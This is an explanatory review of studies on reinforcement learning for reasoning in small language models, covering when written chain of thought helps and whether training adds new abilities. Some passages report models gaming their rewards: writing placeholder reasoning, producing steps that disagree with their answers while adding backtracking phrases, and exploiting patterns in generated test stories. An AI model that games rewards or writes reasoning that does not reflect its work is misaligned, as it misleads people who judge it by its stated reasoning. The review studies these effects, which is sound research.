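Reinforcement learning more than doubled the 7B-1M model's score, but fine-tuning on bare answers did at least as well. The 2-point difference could be due to chance on a test of 600 questions. Fine-tuning scored higher at every model size on this test, but results on the other tests were mixed. The scores before training may be too low because the researchers measured them with a different prompt, one that asked for the reasoning and answer in a structured data format. This would exaggerate the gains from both kinds of training but wouldn't affect the comparison between them.

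The reasoning nearly disappeared in the smaller models. The 1.5B model's responses became 88.4% shorter while its accuracy almost doubled. The 0.5B model reached 85.83% on questions with four levels of belief. In a printed sample, its thinking section contained only "reasoning process here", the same placeholder that the Llama model copied. Early versions of *Logic-RL* had the same problem.

The 7B-1M model kept writing at length, and its reasoning contained useful information. When Lu and colleagues gave this reasoning to GPT-4o-mini along with the story and the question, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.83%. With the concluding sentence removed, accuracy was still 77.33%. Some of the remaining gain may have come from reading the answer, which appears several times before the conclusion in the printed sample. The result shows that the text can help another model, but it doesn't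 show that the 7B-1M model needed the text, and the success of fine-tuning on answers suggests that it might not have.

Reinforcement learning on these questions did not improve the models' mathematics. The 7B-1M model scored 91.13% on the GSM8K word problems before training and 90.83% after it. The other models' scores also fell slightly, even that of the smallest model, which started at 48% and had plenty of room to improve. Fine-tuning on answers brought GSM8K scores close to zero. The fine-tuned models had probably learned to answer every question immediately, which works for a question about where a marble is but not for a problem with several steps of arithmetic.

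### When the skill does not carry over

The models trained by Lu and colleagues clearly beat their starting models on theory-of-mind questions, but they may not have learned a general skill, because the test questions resembled the training questions. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each of the seven possible combinations of three question collections. The model earned 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for the right format.

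Training on conversations from a collection called FANToM raised the model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions, a kind it had practised, from 27.0% to 91.5%. When the researchers used the same kind of conversation but asked the model to list the characters who knew a certain fact, it scored 40.9%, down from 43.0% before training. On OpenToM, a collection the researchers used only for testing, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the starting model scored 59.2%.

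Both starting scores come from a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step. Without that prompt, the model scored 29.6% on the list questions. The best trained model scored 45.9%, so measuring from that lower score would have shown a gain of 16 points instead of 3.

The model also scored highest on the questions that should have been hardest. After training on Hi-ToM questions with one to three levels of belief, it scored 73.3% on one level, 77.5% on two, 86.7% on three and 94.2% on four, although it had not trained on four-level questions. Before training, its scores had generally fallen as the number of levels increased. Training on four-level questions alone lowered its score on one-level questions from 65.8% to 35.0%. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had found patterns in the way a program generates these stories.

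A simple rule may account for this. When characters leave a room one at a time, and each knows what the others saw, the answer to "Where does Dan think Cara thinks Ben thinks the apple is?" is where the apple was when the first of the three left. A four-level question names four of the story's five characters, so it usually includes the first person to leave, and the answer is usually where the object was at that moment. A model could learn this rule without following anyone's beliefs, and the rule would be more reliable for questions with more levels.

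This experiment did not include a model trained to answer immediately, so it cannot show whether the written reasoning contributed to the gains. The trained model did not outperform the starting model on unfamiliar questions.

### Finding, reading and counting things in pictures

Written reasoning can make a model's answers worse when the question is about an image. In *Perception-R1*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small models that accept both images and text on four visual tasks, once with reasoning before the answer and once without. The scores use different measures, all out of 100.

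| Task | Starting model | Trained with reasoning | Trained without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a described object | 86.8 | 75.1 | 89.1 |
| Reading a page of text | 94.4 | 77.3 | 95.7 |
| Counting objects | 60.2 | 74.9 | 78.1 |
| Detecting every object | 16.1 | 25.7 | 28.1 |

In this table, the models trained with reasoning became much worse at locating objects and reading text. They became much better at counting and detecting objects, but the models trained without reasoning improved even more on those tasks.

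The researchers think such tasks require a single direct judgement, with few steps for language to describe. Writing that a dog is to the left of a tree doesn't help a model give the dog's exact coordinates. Counting is a partial exception. The model gave the position of each object before the total, so even the version without a thinking section wrote down intermediate results in a form that suited the task.

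*Perception-R1* does not give the starting models' scores with reasoning, so it is unclear how far the models had recovered from a poor start. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations in *Jigsaw-R1*. They trained models to work out how pieces of a cut-up photograph fit together, then tested them on other visual questions, such as judging distances and counting. The table gives average accuracy on four such tests.

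| Model | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after | Direct answer, before | Direct answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.6 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.6 | 60.9 | 69.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 53.9 | 60.0 | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 43.4 | 56.7 | 61.1 | 71.0 |

Training with reasoning raised every model's score by 3 to 13 points, but each trained model still scored lower than its starting model did when answering directly. Without the direct-answer scores, the results would seem to show that jigsaw puzzles teach visual reasoning.

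Part of the improvement came from ignoring the reasoning. InternVL2.5-2B learned to put little more than its answer in the thinking section. Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept writing out steps, but as its accuracy rose, those steps agreed with its final answer less often, as judged by GPT-4.1. During the same training, it used more phrases that signal backtracking and working backwards, so counting those phrases would have suggested that its reasoning was improving.

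Some models that handle images do better with reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 63.0% on these tests with reasoning and 56.2% without it. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also improved with reasoning, but by less than half a point. Whether reasoning lowers a model's score therefore seems to depend partly on how the model learned to reason about images.

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning made the jigsaw results worse, although it had helped a lot in the Stanford experiments. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 58.9% with fine-tuning and 60.9% without it when it reasoned first, and 69.9% and 73.2% respectively when it answered directly. Fine-tuning also worsened results in the format experiments for a model that did not need the examples. The jigsaw models could already follow the layout, and their examples were responses selected for having the right answer, not responses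 from a much stronger model.

### Recognizing emotions and operating a phone

In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in short videos without a fixed list of labels. Their first version described the evidence, such as a tone of voice or an expression, before naming the emotions. A version that only named the emotions did better. The researchers suggest that the descriptions used in training contained mistakes, and that producing descriptions interfered with learning the part of the task that earned the reward. If mistakes in the descriptions were the main cause, better descriptions might make the reasoning useful.

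Reinforcement learning still helped a good deal when the model wrote no reasoning. This version scored 68.4 on the main test, while an earlier model scored 62.8 after supervised training on the same data, so more data does not explain the difference.

The evidence is more mixed for phone control. In the AITZ test, a model looks at a phone's screen and chooses the next action, such as where to tap. *Think or Not?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that 52.1% of a small model's answers were correct with or without reasoning, and another 14.5% were correct only without it. For reasoning to help on balance, more than 14.5% of the answers would have to be correct only with it. That is possible, because up to a third of the answers could be in that group.

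Because written reasoning may help on some steps but does not help on many others, the researchers trained a model to choose when to use it. When they asked it to skip the reasoning on easy questions, it still wrote out full reasoning every time. So they fine-tuned it on examples with about half of the reasoning passages replaced by blank lines, then used reinforcement learning to reward right answers. On AITZ, the average output for a whole task fell from about 3,600 tokens to 900, with no reported loss of performance.

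The same method had a surprising result in geometry, where written steps ought to help. With the 7B model, accuracy rose from 44% after ordinary GRPO to 61% with the option to skip reasoning, while the average response shrank from 1,069 tokens to 112. But the ordinary version had no supervised fine-tuning in this experiment, so the extra 17 points could have come from the fine-tuning. Responses averaging 112 tokens could also include short calculations, so the result is better evidence that long reasoning was wasteful than that geometry needs no written reasoning.

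### What the tasks that benefit have in common

Written reasoning helps when a model has to work out something that it will need later. To find where two lines in a triangle cross, it must first find the equation of each line, and writing the equations down lets it use them to compute the answer. In the Stanford experiments, causal importance rose on tasks including advanced geometry and the number game Countdown. The collapse in GSM8K scores after training on answers alone supports the same conclusion.

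Written reasoning also helps only when words can express the intermediate result. Words can record an equation or a partly completed grid, but they are poor at describing exactly where an object's edge lies in a picture. A list of coordinates does that better, which may be why counting by position worked well.

These conditions are not enough if the model rarely writes anything useful before training. Rotating a grid of numbers involves intermediate results, but an outcome reward alone did not teach Qwen2.5-3B to write them down. In the Stanford experiments, tasks with higher causal importance before training tended to have higher causal importance afterward (a correlation of 0.40), and the pattern was stronger for sufficiency (0.62). As with unfamiliar formats, training cannot strengthen useful reasoning that never appears, so it strengthens whatever else leads to right answers, which may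 be a shortcut.

The 40 tasks did not include Knights and Knaves. The puzzles seem to meet the conditions, since each deduction depends on earlier ones, and the *Logic-RL* model's responses grew longer as it improved. Longer reasoning tended to have higher causal importance in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (a correlation of 0.7), but length is only indirect evidence. Training the same model to answer the puzzles immediately would show how much of its success depends on what it writes.

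## Does the training give a model abilities it lacked before?

In most experiments on small open models, reinforcement learning does not give the models new abilities. It makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally, but they learn to solve few new problems and sometimes lose the ability to solve a few old ones. The main exceptions are very long training runs and methods that also use solutions written by a stronger model, and the evidence for both is incomplete.

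A trained model can beat its starting model in a fair test, and depend on its chain of thought, even if it solves only problems that the starting model would solve with more attempts. Researchers test for this by giving both models many attempts at each problem.

### Counting the problems within reach

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Sampling exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate, so researchers sample a larger number, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

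pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain only wrong ones. If one of four answers is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 0.5. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, and researchers then average it over all the problems in a test.

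A test with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256:

| Model | Success rate, first problem | Success rate, second problem | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained one when each gets seven attempts at a problem. The trained model is still the better choice for someone who needs a single answer, because 256 attempts help only if a person or program can recognize the correct one.

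Large values of k also make starting scores less unfair. A model that produces a readable answer only half the time still produces about 128 in 256 attempts.

### Starting models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on a large scale. For mathematics, it compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. Several of the trained versions came from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which had reported gains in pass@k. The six tests ranged from GSM8K word problems to AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

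The trained models led when given few attempts per problem (small k). The base models overtook them after tens to hundreds of attempts, depending on the model and test. On the Minerva problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table shows its scores on 821 other problems from that collection and on MATH500.

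| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled pass@1 on both tests and left pass@256 almost unchanged. Five other training algorithms gave similar results at that stage. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose by 3 points, but pass@256 fell by more than 4 points, or about 36 problems. By step 450, the model had gone through its 2,000 training problems almost 29 times, so repeating a small set of problems may have caused part of the drop.

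The individual problems solved show the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

For programming, the starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which *Logic-RL* also used. On a sample of about 50 problems, it solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. This result matters because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

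Smaller studies had similar results. In the one by Du and colleagues, the starting model could already solve all 29 problems whose answers training had corrected. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with reinforcement learning, compared a starting model with its trained version on 30 problems, with 64 attempts at each. The starting model solved 20 and the trained model 19, which included none of the ten that the starting model had failed. The team cancelled a longer training run as a result.

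Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions had a different effect. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1, and its pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every k they tried. This fits Maniparambil and colleagues' puzzle experiment, where fine-tuning on DeepSeek's solutions more than doubled pass@32 on AIME 2025 and reinforcement learning then added little.

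### Right answers by luck

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer without solving the problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right once in 1,000 times. The chance that at least one of 256 guesses is right is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁶ = 0.23

On a 30-problem exam, blind guessing would therefore get about seven problems right at k = 256. With 1,024 attempts, the chance of guessing the answer to a given problem rises to 64%. A model that has narrowed down the plausible answers would do better.

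Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that the base model might be guessing the right answers. They removed the AIME 2024 problems that it could occasionally get right without reasoning, which left 18, and the base model still caught up with the trained one. They then read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems, those solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved seven of these. Five had at least one response with correct reasoning, and one was ambiguous. The trained model had solved six, four of them with correct reasoning. On GSM8K, the base model had correct reasoning for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25.

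Judging the reasoning is difficult even by hand. One of the two base-model responses that the paper prints as examples of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of a set of items. The model adds the four totals to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The result is still the correct 1,119, so the final answer of 73 is right. The method is sound, but a strict marker would reject the solution.

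### Counting only sound solutions

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure than Pass@K. It uses the same formula but counts a response as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right.

They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that another group had trained with reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as it had in Yue and colleagues' study. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is especially useful because the exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The lead was much less apparent on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found sound solutions. The trained model showed no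 improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain why an outcome reward can favour sound reasoning without checking it. Suppose that a share p of the responses to a problem use sound reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and unsound reasoning does so with probability β. In a large group of responses whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average GRPO advantages are

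sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, these come to 1.46 and −0.36. Whenever sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning, training therefore makes it more common. But if p is zero, there is no sound reasoning to reinforce. The argument explains how a model becomes more reliable, but does not show that it can acquire reasoning it never produced before.

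The experimental result depends on the judgments of another language model, an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, because checking so many solutions by hand would have taken too long. The model judged each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues counted solutions under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable. They checked some difficult cases by hand but do not give an overall error rate, and they acknowledge that the model's verdicts were sometimes inconsistent.

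Errors by the judge could favor either model. If it wrongly passed 10% of flawed solutions, a model with ten flawed solutions to a problem would have a 65% chance of getting credit for it. That would mostly help the base model, which more often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, so it cannot explain the trained model's lead. Excessive strictness could explain the lead, because the judge was instructed to treat missing steps as errors. This may have counted against the base model when it used the right approach but explained it briefly. People could measure this effect by marking a random sample of both models' solutions without knowing which model wrote them.

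The reply also covers only mathematics and one main trained model. Luck cannot easily explain why base models caught up in programming. Wen and colleagues point to a different trained model, AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers report a lasting lead on a newer programming test, so the evidence on programming is mixed. Wen and colleagues' own results are good evidence that some of the base model's success on AIME was luck, but they do not show that the trained model solved problems for which the base model had no sound approach.

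### Does longer training help?

*ProRL*, a 2025 Nvidia project, argued that earlier experiments had stopped too early and trained on too narrow a range of tasks. It trains for many more steps on a wide variety of tasks, and periodically resets the reference copy that keeps the model from drifting. Its developers reported that new patterns of reasoning emerged but also, as Wen and colleagues note, acknowledged some losses in pass@k.

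Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, offer a theory of why longer training might matter. In a simplified version of GRPO, the expected change in a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities is

η × π × (A − average A)

where η is the learning rate, π is the token's current probability and A is its advantage. A token that the model picks once in 1,000 times therefore gets very little reinforcement, however useful it is. Early training mostly strengthens good choices that are already common, which can push rare ones out of reach. Later, the common choice is so dominant that it gains little more. If the model then happens to sample a rare choice that works better, training can start to favour it.

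This account allows for early losses and later gains, but for the gains to occur, the rare choice has to survive the first stage and then appear in a sample. In the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 was still falling at the end, so any recovery would have had to come later.

A later test of *ProRL*'s released model was discouraging. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) collected 181 competition problems that at least one of several small open models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Stronger models had confirmed the answers, so the failures did not come from errors in the answer key. The *ProRL* model and DeepScaleR were both trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each solved fewer than 10% of the problems that this base model had failed to solve, even with 1,024 attempts.

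Mayilvahanan and colleagues count every such success as a new ability, but some may be due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing every attempt in one batch of 1,024 and a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the next. Giving the starting model a second batch would show how many of the "new" problems it could solve without the training.

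The test also contains only competition mathematics, whereas *ProRL* trained on many kinds of task, and its model may have gained more on tasks where the starting model was weaker. *What Broke & Why* does not rule this out either, because its team never tried the *ProRL* recipe.

### Adding a few solutions from a teacher

If every response to a problem is wrong, they all get the same outcome reward, so GRPO cannot reinforce one over another. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tries to get around this with a small amount of outside help.

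The researchers give the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts it needs. They then choose 20 to 43 problems at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability, fine-tune the model on a stronger model's solutions to them, and train it with ordinary GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeat the procedure three times.

Across five models and three mathematics tests, the training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The paper reports that the starting models failed on 538 problems in total, and that the trained models solved 226 of these. The trained models left 350 problems unsolved, so they must also have failed on 38 that the starting models had solved. Chance could explain some changes in each direction, but it is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

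The counts are not fully reliable, however. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper lists 86 unsolved problems before training, while its pass@256 scores imply 53.

The low starting scores are a more serious concern. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH500 on the first attempt before training and 34.4% after it. Another group, discussed below, measured 76% for the base version of that model with no reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues relied on to judge AIME solutions scored 0% on AIME 2024 in Cai and colleagues' experiment. These models were probably reaching the output length limit or failing to state a readable answer. A large k reduces such problems but does not remove them if nearly every attempt fails in the same way. Some of the rise in pass@256 may therefore come from learning to finish with a readable answer, as in the experiments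 on format.

The cause is also unclear, because ordinary reinforcement learning used no teacher solutions and Cai and colleagues do not report a version trained on the teacher solutions alone. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's work can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, so the teacher solutions may have supplied the new ability and reinforcement learning may have made it reliable.

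Search agents may be another exception. *KARL* (2026) describes a system that trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to answer questions by searching through documents. After three rounds of training, its best result in two attempts was better than the starting model's best in 16. *KARL* presents this as evidence of new ability, and an agent that can act, see what happens and try something else has more chances to discover an approach. But 16 attempts are too few to be sure, because in mathematics trained models often kept their lead over the starting models well past 16 attempts before losing it.

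### What changes in the text

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer. Pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 rose from 10.00% to 19.32%. The researchers then tried to reproduce the gain by making small changes to the base model's output during generation.

In the main experiment, both models read the same text and a program compared their most probable next tokens. If the tokens differed, the program inserted the trained model's choice; otherwise, the base model continued as usual. These insertions occurred at only about 4% of positions, but they raised pass@1 to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

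The trained model supplied only 4% of the tokens, but this was more help than it sounds. The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so it supplied about 250 in each. In a sample of 38 successful responses, about three-quarters of the changes affected ordinary words, but the trained model also changed about five numbers per response. Each token it inserted influenced everything the base model wrote afterwards, and the responses grew to nearly twice their usual length.

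The trained model usually began its responses with "Alright, I have this problem". Making the base model start with "Alright", with no other help, raised its pass@1 to 13.23%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training. All the tests used a single prompt in a chat layout, so "Alright" may have worked partly by correcting for a prompt that did not suit the base model. Unfinished answers explain less of the gain. About 12% of the base model's AIME responses had no final answer, and if these had been right as often as the others, its score would have risen by only about 1.4 points.

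The later choices added another 5.2 points, and simple rules could not reproduce them. The trained model wrote "Wait" almost six times per response, while the base model hardly ever did. But when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" where the trained model tended to, its score fell to 4.48%. Under a looser rule, all 282 responses with six or more forced uses were wrong. The trained model had learned when writing "Wait" was useful, along with many less visible choices.

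The combined system also solved more problems when it had many attempts:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The base model again caught up with the trained one, at 256 attempts. With borrowed tokens, it scored 6.1 points higher than the trained model, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. It also scored 5.9 points higher than the base model without them, but this difference is less certain because the confidence interval just includes zero. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern.

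The result suggests that training teaches the model useful choices and, separately, makes its responses too similar. Zhang and colleagues say the result does not establish whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning that was unavailable to the base model. The combined system uses two models, and 256 attempts cannot show everything that either could write.

### What this means for structure rewards

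Most of these runs rewarded only the final answer, so they do not directly show whether rewarding structured reasoning can add new abilities, but they do suggest where it might help.

The formula from Wen and colleagues helps explain why rewarding valid steps improved the quality of reasoning so much on logic problems. In the PRoSFI experiment on hard true-or-false problems, 91% of the outcome-trained model's responses were right, but only 22% were both right and soundly argued. If sound arguments always led to the right answer, unsound ones must have done so about 89% of the time. The gap between α and β was then only 0.11, so an outcome reward barely favoured sound reasoning. On AIME, where a flawed argument rarely produces the right number, an outcome reward favours sound reasoning much more strongly, and a process reward can add less.

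Process rewards have one clear theoretical advantage on problems the model almost never solves. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and training samples eight responses, more than 99% of the groups contain only wrong answers. The model learns nothing from these groups with an outcome reward, but a reward for new valid deductions, such as SPRING's, can still favour the attempts that made more progress. This could help the model learn to solve such problems, as long as it already produces some of the right steps and the reward does not encourage valid steps that don't contribute to a solution.

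The experiments on step rewards mostly reported accuracy on single attempts, so they did not test whether the training gives a model new abilities. A test would need to train the same starting model with and without the process reward, then compare the two resulting models on problems that the starting model failed to solve in hundreds of attempts. It would also need to check the reasoning, because repeated guessing can produce a correct answer. Eight random guesses at a true-or-false question include a correct one 99.6% of the time, and 256 guesses at an eight-character Knights and Knaves puzzle include one 63% of the time. A solver can check the steps on these problems, so the test would not have to rely on a language model as judge.

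A structure reward could also make matters worse by favouring one way of reasoning, which would reduce variety. Maniparambil and colleagues tried to increase variety by giving a bonus for unusual correct solutions. The bonus's effect on pass@32 is some of the best evidence that rewarding something besides correctness can increase the number of problems a model solves, though it comes from a single starting model.

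Results from small open models do not establish the limits of the much more capable AI systems that solved open mathematical problems in 2026, finding proofs that no one had written down before. But those successes do not show whether the ability came from pretraining, worked examples or reinforcement learning. A system that makes thousands of attempts and checks each one can also succeed with an approach that it rarely finds.
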